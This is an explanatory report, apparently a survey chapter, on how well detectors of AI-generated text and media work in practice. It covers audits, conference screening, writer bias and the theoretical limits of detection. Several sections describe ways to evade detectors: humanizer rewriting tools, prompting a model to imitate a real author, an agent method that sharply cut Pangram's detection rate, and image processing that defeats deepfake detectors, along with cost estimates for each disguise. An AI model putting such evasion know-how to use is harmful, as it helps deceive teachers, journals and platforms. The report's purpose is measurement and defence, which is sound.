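In the first row, the 23 classifiers' false positives add up. Together they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If their errors were independent, they would have flagged about 21%, but some of the errors fell on the same abstracts. The single classifier avoids this problem but misses a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it was trained on some of them. Training it on all the available rewrites did not help.

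The choice is less stark in the second row, where the researchers put the 23 scores for each abstract on a common scale, took the highest, and set one threshold for the whole group of classifiers. At nearly the same false positive rate as the single classifier, the group missed half as many Muse-Glimmer rewrites. But it requires 23 times as many checks for each abstract, and a new classifier for every release.

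Whether a detector has already been trained on a new model's text matters more than the detection method. Before the training data included Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, the single classifier missed more than half of them. The 22 other specialised classifiers, each with its own threshold, together missed 17.8%.

### Pangram on new models

Journals are more likely to buy a detector than to train one, so Nakajima and Mizuno tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram, the product that did best in the 2025 audit. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5's rewrites to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer's, even though the researchers counted "AI-assisted" verdicts as detections. The weighted average miss rate across all versions and fields was about 32%.

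This is far more than the 1 to 3% that Jabarian and Imas found. The difference may be partly due to the texts, since scientific abstracts are short and formal and these rewrites stayed close to the originals. New models probably also contributed. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) dates version 3.3.2 to 18 May 2026, almost three months before Muse-Glimmer appeared. But Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant relationship between a model's age and Pangram's miss rate, so release dates do not explain the overall pattern.

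After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts they had the model write, though it detected older models' text almost perfectly. The gap lasted about ten weeks, until Pangram's version 3.3.2 greatly improved detection. In Pangram's own test at the time, the detector had caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's output. Ren and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but suggested that their prompt and the length of the texts might have contributed. A detector's miss rate evidently depends on what people ask a model to write as well as on which model they use.

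Pangram has since replaced version 3 with Pangram 4. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports the company's own figures of a 99.66% true positive rate and one false positive per 24,000 human documents. The new version is six times larger, and the price for automated use rose two- to tenfold depending on document length. An average true positive rate does not measure how well the detector will catch text from a new AI model in the first weeks after that model's release.

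### Screening conference papers

In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram 3.3.2 on its position papers, which argue for a point of view. Its rules for these papers allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and scores the paper by the share of windows it flags (NeurIPS, 2026). With windows of this size, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100%.

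The organisers worried that a little AI text could cause Pangram to flag a whole window, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. This cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. The stricter test also misses more AI-written papers. All ten papers that the organisers had ChatGPT write scored at least 90% with long windows, but only seven did with short ones. To check for false positives, they ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, and none scored even 50%.

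NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%. In 101 of these cases, it combined a lower score with other evidence, such as an author's statement that they had not used AI. For another 123 papers, it asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rules.

If 18.4% is also the true share of AI-written papers, then 184 of every 1,000 submissions are AI-written and 816 are not. The table applies the error rates from Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts to these numbers, on the assumption that all the AI-written papers come from the same model.

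| Detector | Model the authors used | AI papers caught | AI papers missed | Human papers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | GPT-5 | 172 | 12 | 0.2 | 99.9% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Muse-Glimmer | 37 | 147 | 0.2 | 99.6% |
| 23 classifiers, own thresholds | Muse-Glimmer | 181 | 3 | 97 | 65% |
| 23 classifiers, shared threshold | Muse-Glimmer | 154 | 30 | 9 | 94% |
| Classifier trained on Meta's earlier versions | Muse-Glimmer | 7 | 177 | 8 | 46% |

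AI text is common enough here that a detector with few false positives has excellent precision even when it misses most of its targets. This makes the task much easier than looking for intrusions. But an editor who looks only at precision would see almost no difference between the first two rows, although Pangram misses 12 papers in one and 147 in the other. AI text is common elsewhere too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited.

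The share of papers a conference rejects is therefore a poor estimate of how many are AI-written. If a detector with almost no false positives catches 93.5% of AI papers and flags 18.4% of submissions, the true share is about 20%. If it catches 68%, which was Pangram's average on the abstracts, the true share is about 27%. These detection rates may not apply to full papers, which contain much more text.

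A detector may also correctly flag text whose author did nothing wrong, as with benign triggers in network security. NeurIPS acknowledged that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly often can't be distinguished from those who don't. Its request for proof was a good second check because it used information Pangram did not have. Authors had to supply earlier versions of their paper and show that AI had not added new substance. But the 178 rejected papers did not normally get this check, since NeurIPS allowed no standard appeal.

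### Whose writing detectors misjudge

A detector's false positive rate can be much higher for some writers than its average. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on essays Chinese students wrote for an English test. One detector flagged nearly 98% of them as AI-written, while the seven detectors rarely flagged essays by native speakers. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable.

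The two groups of essays may also have differed in subject and purpose. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing the same manuscripts before and after professional editing. An editing company gave them 135,389 manuscripts written in English by non-native speakers. The table shows false positive rates for five of the 13 public detectors they tested, on documents from before 2023.

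| Detector | Design | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Word probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Word probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Log-likelihood | Word probabilities | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |

The extreme rates are partly due to Park and colleagues' method, which rescaled every detector's scores and used the same threshold for all of them. The changes within each row are better evidence. Even though the author and content stayed the same, editing made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag the text as AI-written and MAGE less likely. Binoculars may look the fairest only because it flags very little; it caught a median of 2.5% of the rewritten PNAS abstracts. The study did not include commercial products such as Pangram, whose false positive rates are much lower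 than most of the rates reported here.

Detectors also miss more AI text in some fields and languages than in others. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed 45.2% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences but 26.5% in the social sciences. If those rates hold for submissions, a social scientist who breaks a journal's rules on AI is about a third more likely to be caught than a medical researcher who does the same. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages.

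### Adapting as text arrives

Retraining a detector on a new model's output fixes most of the misses, but it can't happen until that output is available. Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, in which a detector learns from the unlabelled texts submitted to it. The method relies on similarities between texts from the same model. A single essay from an unknown model may look human, but a hundred in the same batch share patterns.

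Their main method works as follows.

1. The developer keeps a collection of texts that people certainly wrote.
2. The detector receives a batch of new texts, some human and some from an unfamiliar model.
3. It estimates what share of the batch resembles the known human texts.
4. It provisionally treats the rest as AI-written and trains a classifier to separate them from the known human texts.
5. It repeats the estimate and the training until the two groups are stable.

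Ren and colleagues tested this on single sentences from scientific abstracts. An ordinary classifier trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of sentences by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Classifiers trained on each new model's labelled output nearly always caught more than 89% of that model's sentences, and the adaptive detectors did about as well. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so the computing costs little.

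These results are promising but not comparable with those at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers tested on equal numbers of human and AI sentences, and in a related experiment their adaptive detectors wrongly flagged about 10% of the human sentences. A detector for whole documents could be much stricter because it has more text to analyse. The method also needs enough texts from the new model in each batch, which a large provider would have but a teacher with 30 essays might not. Human texts can also resemble one another, for instance when a whole class follows the same template.

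Changes in human writing may be the harder problem. To measure their effect, Ren and colleagues imagined that language models had spread in 2010, leaving developers with no reliable human text from later years. They trained a classifier on 2010 abstracts and tested it on later ones. Its false positive rate on human sentences rose from 14% in 2010 to 27% in 2020. An adaptive detector that started from known AI text instead of known human text stayed at about 10%, but it was worse at catching AI text.

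Developers today are in much the same position with text from after 2022. They can still generate labelled AI text, but they can no longer assume that a person wrote a recent text. The only solution Ren and colleagues know of is to pay people to write under supervision, and paid writing may differ from what people write for themselves. People may also pick up habits from the AI text they read. If human and AI writing became statistically identical, no detector that relies on the text alone could do better than chance.

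## Deliberate disguise of AI-written text

Most writers in the journal and conference tests had done nothing to hide their use of AI. Others do try to hide it, including students who want to hand in machine-written essays as their own and marketers who want search engines to treat hundreds of generated blog posts as human work. Online services sell both groups "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors miss it. A writer can also have a model imitate a real person from the start.

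### Rewriting tools

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 rewriting tools. All three researchers work for Pangram, which sells a detector. They graded the tools on writing quality alone. Eight kept the tone and vocabulary of the original, four made the writing noticeably worse, and seven often produced clumsy or broken text, in some cases with invented citations or rows of question marks. The researchers then had a language model compare original and rewritten passages and pick the more fluent one. It picked the rewritten passage 26% of the time for the best group of tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. If rewriting had no effect on fluency, the figure would be about 50%, so even the best group tended to make the text less fluent.

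The table shows how detectors performed on student essays, and on AI-written essays before and after the better tools rewrote them. Each detector used its default threshold.

| Detector | Human essays flagged | AI essays caught | Rewritten AI essays caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1.5% | 95.6% | 34.5% |
| Binoculars | 5.4% | 94.4% | 29.7% |
| The researchers' classifier, trained without rewritten text | 0.3% | 100% | 73.1% |
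| The same classifier, trained with rewritten text | 3.4% | 100% | 97.5% |

Open research detectors can also be evaded. Tufts, Zhao and Li tested seven of them, including Binoculars, in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* and found that even moderate effort by the writer to disguise the text greatly reduced detection.

Much of the recovery in the last row of the table comes from flagging more essays of every kind. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, and 100 of the essays are AI-written and then rewritten by a tool. The classifier without special training catches 73 of them and wrongly flags about two honest students. The retrained one catches 97 and wrongly flags about 31, so 76% of its flags are correct, compared with 97% for the first classifier. With both thresholds set to allow 5% false positives, the first classifier caught 95.7% of the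 rewritten essays and the second caught 98.3%. Retraining removed more than half of the misses at that setting, but a looser threshold alone would have achieved most of the improvement in the table.

Retraining took little money or data, however. The researchers bought basic one-month subscriptions to the tools and rewrote as much text as those allowed, which came to less than 1% of the training data. An antivirus company has to wait for a sample of new malware, whereas anyone can buy a humanizer and produce labelled examples the same day. The sellers can't easily prevent this, because they need to advertise to students.

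Masrour and colleagues also built a rewriting tool to evade their own detector. The detector still caught 93.2% of the tool's output at the default threshold, and the rewritten text read about as well as that of the middle group of tools. However, this was only one round of testing, and the same team built both the tool and the detector. A seller who adjusted a tool after every detector update might evade detection more often.

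### Imitating a real author

In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a test of three commercial detectors. The test used 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before ChatGPT's release by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three language models then each wrote one passage imitating each author and another on the same topic from a plain request, giving 297 AI passages of each kind.

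| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Blog imitations missed | Fiction imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

OriginalityAI missed almost one in five imitations, and Pangram missed one in five of those written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, missing 16 of 33. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which probably reduce the stylistic patterns that distinguish a model's writing from a person's. Pangram also did poorly on the rewritten PNAS abstracts, which stayed close to human originals.

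Two details make the results less alarming. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" (part human, part AI) as a miss. Counting those verdicts as hits would have put Pangram's miss rate at 6% and GPTZero's at 9%. Pangram and GPTZero also flagged no human passages, though zero errors in 495 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%.

Imitation takes a writer far less effort than malware authors spend on disguise. Epoch AI did not measure how good the imitations were, so it is unclear how much quality the writer gives up. It also tested only this kind of disguise, on the detector versions available in June 2026.

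### What a disguise is worth

*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, September 2026) reports a way of composing text that cut Pangram's detection rate from 77% to 24%, at up to 30 times the price per query. The average price of a text rose from about 10 cents to about $1.80, excluding some computing costs.

The extra $1.70 buys a better chance of passing, by 53 percentage points. It is worth paying if

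0.53 × value of passing > $1.70

which means that passing must be worth a little over $3 to the writer. Nearly any student would value a passed essay at more than that, particularly if the alternative is a charge of cheating. Price is therefore no real obstacle to a student, though the trouble of setting up the system may be.

Disguising a fake review is worth the money only if each review that stays up brings the seller more than about $3 in profit, which is plausible for an expensive appliance and unlikely for a phone case. The price might be lower because reviews are shorter than the texts in the study, but a seller usually wants many of them.

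Bulk spam earns far too little to cover this cost. The pharmacy campaign described earlier earned about $4 per million emails, so $1.80 is roughly 450,000 times what one message brought in. Even the undisguised text, at 10 cents, would be far too expensive. A detector that forces writers to pay for disguise can therefore deter those who send millions of messages, while hardly affecting someone who needs to get only one text past it.

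### A limit on every detector

The writers discussed so far had to get past particular detectors. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked what the best possible detector could achieve. Their answer depends on the total variation distance, d, between human and AI text. Any rule for selecting texts will pick out some share of the AI texts and some share of the human texts, and d is the largest difference between those shares that any rule could produce. It is 0 if human and AI writers are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

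A detector with a fixed threshold is one such rule. Its true positive rate t and false positive rate f must therefore satisfy

t ≤ f + d

On a graph of t against f, the ROC curve can't rise above a line that starts at height d and reaches 1 where f is 1 − d. The area above that line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − d. Subtracting it from the whole square gives the bound:

ROC area ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2 = ½ + d − d²/2

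For d = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, hardly better than guessing. For d = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The limits are stricter for a user who can accept only 1% false positives.

| Distance d | Highest possible ROC area | Highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The mathematics is sound and applies to disguised text as well as undisguised text. Its practical importance depends on the size of d. Nobody can measure d directly for whole essays, because there are too many possible essays. But any detector's results give a minimum, since d must be at least t − f. The retrained classifier in *DAMAGE* caught 97.5% of rewritten essays and flagged 3.4% of human ones, so d was at least about 0.94 for those essays. For the scientific imitations in Epoch AI's test, Pangram's results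 imply that d was about 0.75 or more, allowing for the small sample. In both cases the disguised text was still very different from the human text, and weaknesses in particular detectors caused most of the misses.

An experiment by Sadasivan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used software to paraphrase AI-written news passages, then ran a detector based on word probabilities on the results. The detector's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.965 to 0.252, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. It usually rated a human passage as more machine-like than a paraphrased AI one. Anyone who knew this could reverse its scores and get an area of about 0.75.

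A low detection rate doesn't show that d is small, because a different or retrained detector might do much better. Pangram's 24% detection rate in the September study implies only that d is at least about 0.24.

### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but dispute the pessimistic conclusion because d describes a single sample. A detector that can examine many samples from the same source has to tell apart two large collections, and the distance between them grows towards 1 as they get bigger.

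Suppose, for example, that 55% of a model's sentences contain a small stylistic habit, compared with 45% of a person's, and that they don't differ in any other way. Then d is 0.1 for one sentence. If the sentences were independent, a detector that checks many of them and flags the source when more than half contain the habit would get these results.

| Sentences examined | AI sources flagged | Human sources flagged |
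|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 401 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The gap between the two expected counts grows in proportion to the number of sentences, but random variation in each count grows only with its square root. The gap eventually dwarfs the variation. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a general formula in which the number of samples needed for an ROC area of A grows as

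(1/d²) × log(1/(1 − A))

If d halves, detection therefore requires four times as much text. Detection becomes impossible only if d is exactly 0, but when d is small it may require more text than anyone has.

Sentences in the same essay share a topic and a purpose, so they aren't independent, and each new one adds less information than the table assumes. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their formula to this case and find that the detector needs more text when the dependence is stronger. The formula also requires all the text to come from the same source, so it doesn't apply if a student writes half of an essay and a model writes the rest.

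Their experiments with older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, broadly fit the theory. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its area under the ROC curve from 0.73 to 0.97. A second independent text couldn't add that much if the classifier had made the best possible use of the first, so it was probably a poor detector to begin with. Paraphrasing reduced another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer texts.

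The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also criticises the bound for ignoring the length and number of texts, but notes that paraphrasing can still make detection hard. The two positions largely apply to different users. A social network can pool hundreds of posts from a suspicious account, and a shop can pool a seller's reviews, but a teacher often has only one 500-word essay. Single short texts are the hardest to classify, and Chicago Booth reports that the commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's audit were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

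### Whether models are converging on human writing

The bound does not predict that detection will fail unless d shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming it does, and they tested the assumption in two ways. First, they trained small neural networks of different sizes on an artificial language of three-word sequences, and the larger networks reproduced it more closely. Second, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text it had learned from. To make the distance measurable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The larger models' output was again closer to the text they had been trained to imitate.

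GPT-2 mostly continued text in the style of its training data. Companies now also train their models to be helpful, clear and safe, and this training doesn't particularly push the models to write like an average person. The gap between AI and human writing still looks wide, since Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers caught nearly all rewrites by models whose text they were trained on, including models from 2026.

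The models also have recognisable styles. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had language models guess which company's model had written a story, news article or opinion piece. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. The clues it cited included OpenAI models' hedged claims and Gemini's stacked adjectives. If these companies' models were converging on ordinary human prose, such differences should be fading. Desai and colleagues cite several studies that found AI writing becoming more uniform, but that can happen without it becoming more like human writing.

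A company could still train a model to match human writing in the future, and models in Epoch AI's test could already move some way towards it when asked. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that a model could match human writing exactly, because people write in so many different ways, but text meant to evade detection only needs to resemble the writing of one plausible person.

### Language models as detectors

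Better models may lower the limit on what any detector can achieve, but they can also bring real detectors closer to that limit. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, tested this with 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They gave each model a single document, without tools or examples, and asked who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas.

On a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026. Across 61 models, accuracy on the two questions had a correlation of 0.94 with an index of general ability. On a larger set of 36,427 documents, Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts, and Gemini flagged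 one.

These figures are mostly for text that nobody had tried to disguise, and the models did worse when AI had contributed less to the text. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. Some of those edits were very light, so missing them may not matter much.

A cheat can defeat any detector of AI prose by writing up a model's ideas in their own words, because the prose is then human. On a small set of stories written this way, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68% for a detector trained for the task. If the result holds for essays, even the most laborious disguise may leave evidence. But a teacher would find it hard to punish a student for ideas that merely resemble a model's.

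Checking text this way is also cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1. A defender has to check human-written texts too, so if one text in ten is AI-written, screening costs 27 cents per AI text with GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.76 with Pangram. The writer who used the costly disguise paid about $1.80 per text. Experienced human readers are more expensive. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one of 300 articles, but each reading cost about $2.70, or nearly $14 for five.

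Language models can sometimes identify the human author as well, which could expose a text handed in under the wrong name. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Paraphrasing a text with a model only partly protected its author, because the content still contained clues. On Reddit comments, for example, paraphrasing cut Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 17% to 10%.

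A model's ability to recognise who wrote a text depends on how much of that person's writing it has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of fewer than 2% of stories and public reviews when it reported not knowing the writer at all, and most students would be unknown to it. A teacher could give it a student's earlier essays for comparison, but Desai and colleagues did not test this.

A model's knowledge of a particular writer also helps it imitate that writer. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and then asked it to name the author of each imitation. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 users whom it knew well and had identified from their real comments, but for none of the 149 whom it neither knew nor had identified.

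## Detectors of AI-generated images, audio and video

The best detectors of AI-generated images, audio and video score 95% or more in laboratory tests, but many do little better than guessing on fakes that have circulated online. Their task should be easier than detecting AI-written text, because a generator has far more places to leave traces that no viewer would notice. A single frame of high-definition video has nearly a million pixels, each with three colour values, while a 500-word essay has about 3,000 characters.

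### What the detectors look for

Some detectors look for traces of the generator's method. Older image generators, called generative adversarial networks, enlarge a small grid of numbers into a picture, which leaves faint repeating patterns. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports that early detectors relied on these patterns. Newer generators, called diffusion models, start with random noise and remove it in steps. They leave different traces, so a detector built for the old patterns may miss their images.

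Physical and biological errors, such as an impossible hand or lips that don't match the speech, are not specific to one type of generator. However, they become rarer as generators improve, and some also occur in genuine material, such as mismatched lips in a dubbed film.

Most current detectors learn from labelled examples, and they may learn either a lasting property of generated images or a quirk of how those examples were collected. In GenImage, a standard dataset, the real and generated images differ in compression, so a detector can score well by recognising the compression alone. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compressed all the generated images before testing to reduce this problem.

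### Laboratory scores and real fakes

The usual reference point for field performance is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possible deepfakes on social media or submitted to a free checking service in 2024. Deepfakes are AI-generated or AI-altered media that usually show a person. The table gives areas under the ROC curve. For unmodified research detectors, each figure is the average of three detectors for that medium.

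| Medium | Research detectors, original tests | Research detectors, 2024 collection | Best research detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The detectors lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake. Later papers often report this as a loss of about half of their area under the ROC curve, but guessing already scores 0.5. The collection is harder than ordinary social media, because people mostly submitted items they couldn't judge. The commercial audio score is probably too high, since the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The retrained detectors also had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, where the fakes came from the same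 year and sources.

Commercial tools did somewhat better on political deepfakes. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), the best tool labelled 93.5% of images correctly, but only one other tool scored above 90%.

The newest field test of image detectors is *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). The team searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for images that had circulated with claims about events. Reviewers accepted an image as AI-made only if there was specific evidence, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The team then ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs. The table shows five of the detectors, with precision calculated for a base rate of 1 in 100.

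| Detector | Type | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | Image detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 10% |
| PE-518 | Image detector | 22.8% | 1.7% | 12% |
| FakeVLM | Language model trained to spot fakes | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose model | 40.5% | 1.7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 28% |

PE-518 had averaged 95% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on fakes and on real images) across eight earlier collections, but it scored 61% here. A new threshold would not restore the lost accuracy, because the area under the ROC curve also fell for all ten specialised image detectors.

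The general-purpose models did best partly because they know about the world. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing irregular flames and the fact that the sign had survived the blaze. Some images also came with useful clues, such as a caption or a video generator's visible mark. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 images out of the surrounding posts, Gemini's true positive rate on them fell from 78% to 60%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 62% to 34%. Knowledge of events stays useful when a new generator appears, but it helps little with a picture of an ordinary scene, such as someone's kitchen. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports, however, that most chatbots tested in a 2026 Brennan Center study couldn't identify AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves.

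### New generators

Detectors fail on fakes collected in the field for several reasons, which are hard to separate. To isolate the effect of new generators, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 fake clips of people speaking in public for *DF26*, using seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They based each fake on one of 271 real clips and gave all the clips the same length, resolution and encoding.

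The nine detectors tested were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection in which most fakes alter only the face. The detector that had done best on a newer collection of face fakes fell from an ROC area of 0.94 to 0.50, and no detector scored above 0.70.

Much of this loss came from outdated training data. The researchers retrained one detector on clips from a single open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. The detector's ROC area rose to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data, including Google's Veo 3.1, but stayed at about 0.70 on a fourth, Kling 3.0. Training on a different open-source generator, Wan 2.2, left the average ROC area almost unchanged, and training on a third, LTX 2.3, lowered it. Some generators evidently leave similar traces in their videos, but a developer can't easily tell in advance which ones.

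Other studies suggest that the training data matter more than the detector's design. *EA-Swin* (2026) reports that its detector, trained on some recent generators, was 97.4% accurate on others. In the same study, ForgeLens, an older design, scored 97.7% on generators seen in training. But in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), ForgeLens had an ROC area between 0.48 and 0.70 on fake footage of wars and disasters from nine generators. With thresholds that allowed 5% false positives, the seven conventional detectors in that study caught an average of 3 to 7% of each generator's fakes, about the same as the 5% that flagging videos at random would catch.

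### Compression and resizing

Social media platforms compress and shrink uploaded videos, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors use. Liang and colleagues simulated this on 150 real clips and the fakes made from them, changing only the processing and not the generators. The table shows average results for five set-ups of language-model detectors trained on AI video. The false positive rates are calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

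| Version of the video | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46% | 27% |
| Re-encoded | 30% | 21% |
| Re-encoded, with a news badge added | 14% | 12% |
| Re-encoded, half the width and height, fewer frames, news badge | 1.4% | 7% |

Halving the width and height reduced detection more than any other single change, cutting the true positive rate for re-encoded fakes from 30% to 8%. The detectors had apparently learned to associate news graphics with real footage, since the badge did not alter the scene. In the last row, the detectors flagged real videos more often than fakes, and flagging more videos of both kinds would not fix that.

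Developers can prepare detectors for such damage by training them on degraded copies. Gushchin and colleagues built a competition around this idea, with images from 42 generators and 36 kinds of processing. Running such detectors can take a lot of computing power. One entrant, Ant International, combined two models with 7 billion parameters each and checked about 2.2 images a second on one graphics processor, or 190,000 a day.

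Audio detectors have a similar problem. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that they get worse under ordinary compression and much worse under neural codecs, which compress speech with a neural network and then rebuild it. Many speech generators use the same rebuilding step, so some developers train detectors to treat its traces as a sign that audio is fake. Those detectors were the most fragile, because genuine recordings sent through a neural codec have these traces too. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, background music also lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18%, mostly because the detectors missed more fakes.

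### Deliberate evasion

Someone who wants to hide a fake can choose the processing that harms a detector most. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) reports that publicly available image tools, which need no special expertise, evaded detection 25% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector, when the evader used the best tool against each one. This costs almost nothing, compared with about $1.70 for the text disguise described earlier. An evader who doesn't know which detector a platform uses would do worse than these figures suggest. The test also didn't retrain the detectors on the altered images, so it measures what the first evasion requires but not what adapting to an updated detector would require.

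### What people can see

Shykula and colleagues also tested people, mostly students at technical universities. In 232 sessions, participants watched silent five-second clips from the new collection and two older collections, without knowing how many were fake.

| Collection | Fakes recognised | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|
| DF26, recent generators | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| CelebDF++, altered faces | 74.5% | 24.5% |
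| DeepSpeak v2, altered faces and speech | 69.8% | 27.2% |

People called about the same share of real clips fake in every collection, but they missed many more of the newer fakes. If one clip in 100 were fake, only about 2% of the DF26 clips that people called fake would actually be fake. They flagged 25% of the fakes that one generator, LTX 2.3, made from a real first frame, almost the same share as for real clips. Three detectors still had areas under the ROC curve of 0.80 to 0.84 on those fakes, so the clips contained evidence that people couldn't see.

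How often people recognise fakes varies with the generator. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised 76% of fakes from OmniWeaving but 41% from Seedance 2.0. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 people recognised 79% of fakes animated from a still image and 43% of those made from a text description. In Shykula and colleagues' study, fakes made from a still image were generally harder to recognise. The smaller study had only six fakes of each kind, so the choice of clips and tools may explain the difference.

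Training helps somewhat. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 30-minute lesson improved US intelligence analysts' ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Professional checkers also have methods other than visual inspection. Chandra and colleagues' team searched for the original source of each item, which can settle cases where the pixels are inconclusive.

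### An edited photograph and an election fake

A detector's classification of an image as real can mean little, as one fraud in Yu and colleagues' collection shows. According to the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News, someone submitted an AI-edited photograph of a shopfront as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. The edit had removed two parked vehicles. None of the 24 detectors classified the original as real and the edited version as fake. The collection has 20 such edits with known originals, and for 17 of them most detectors classified both versions as real.

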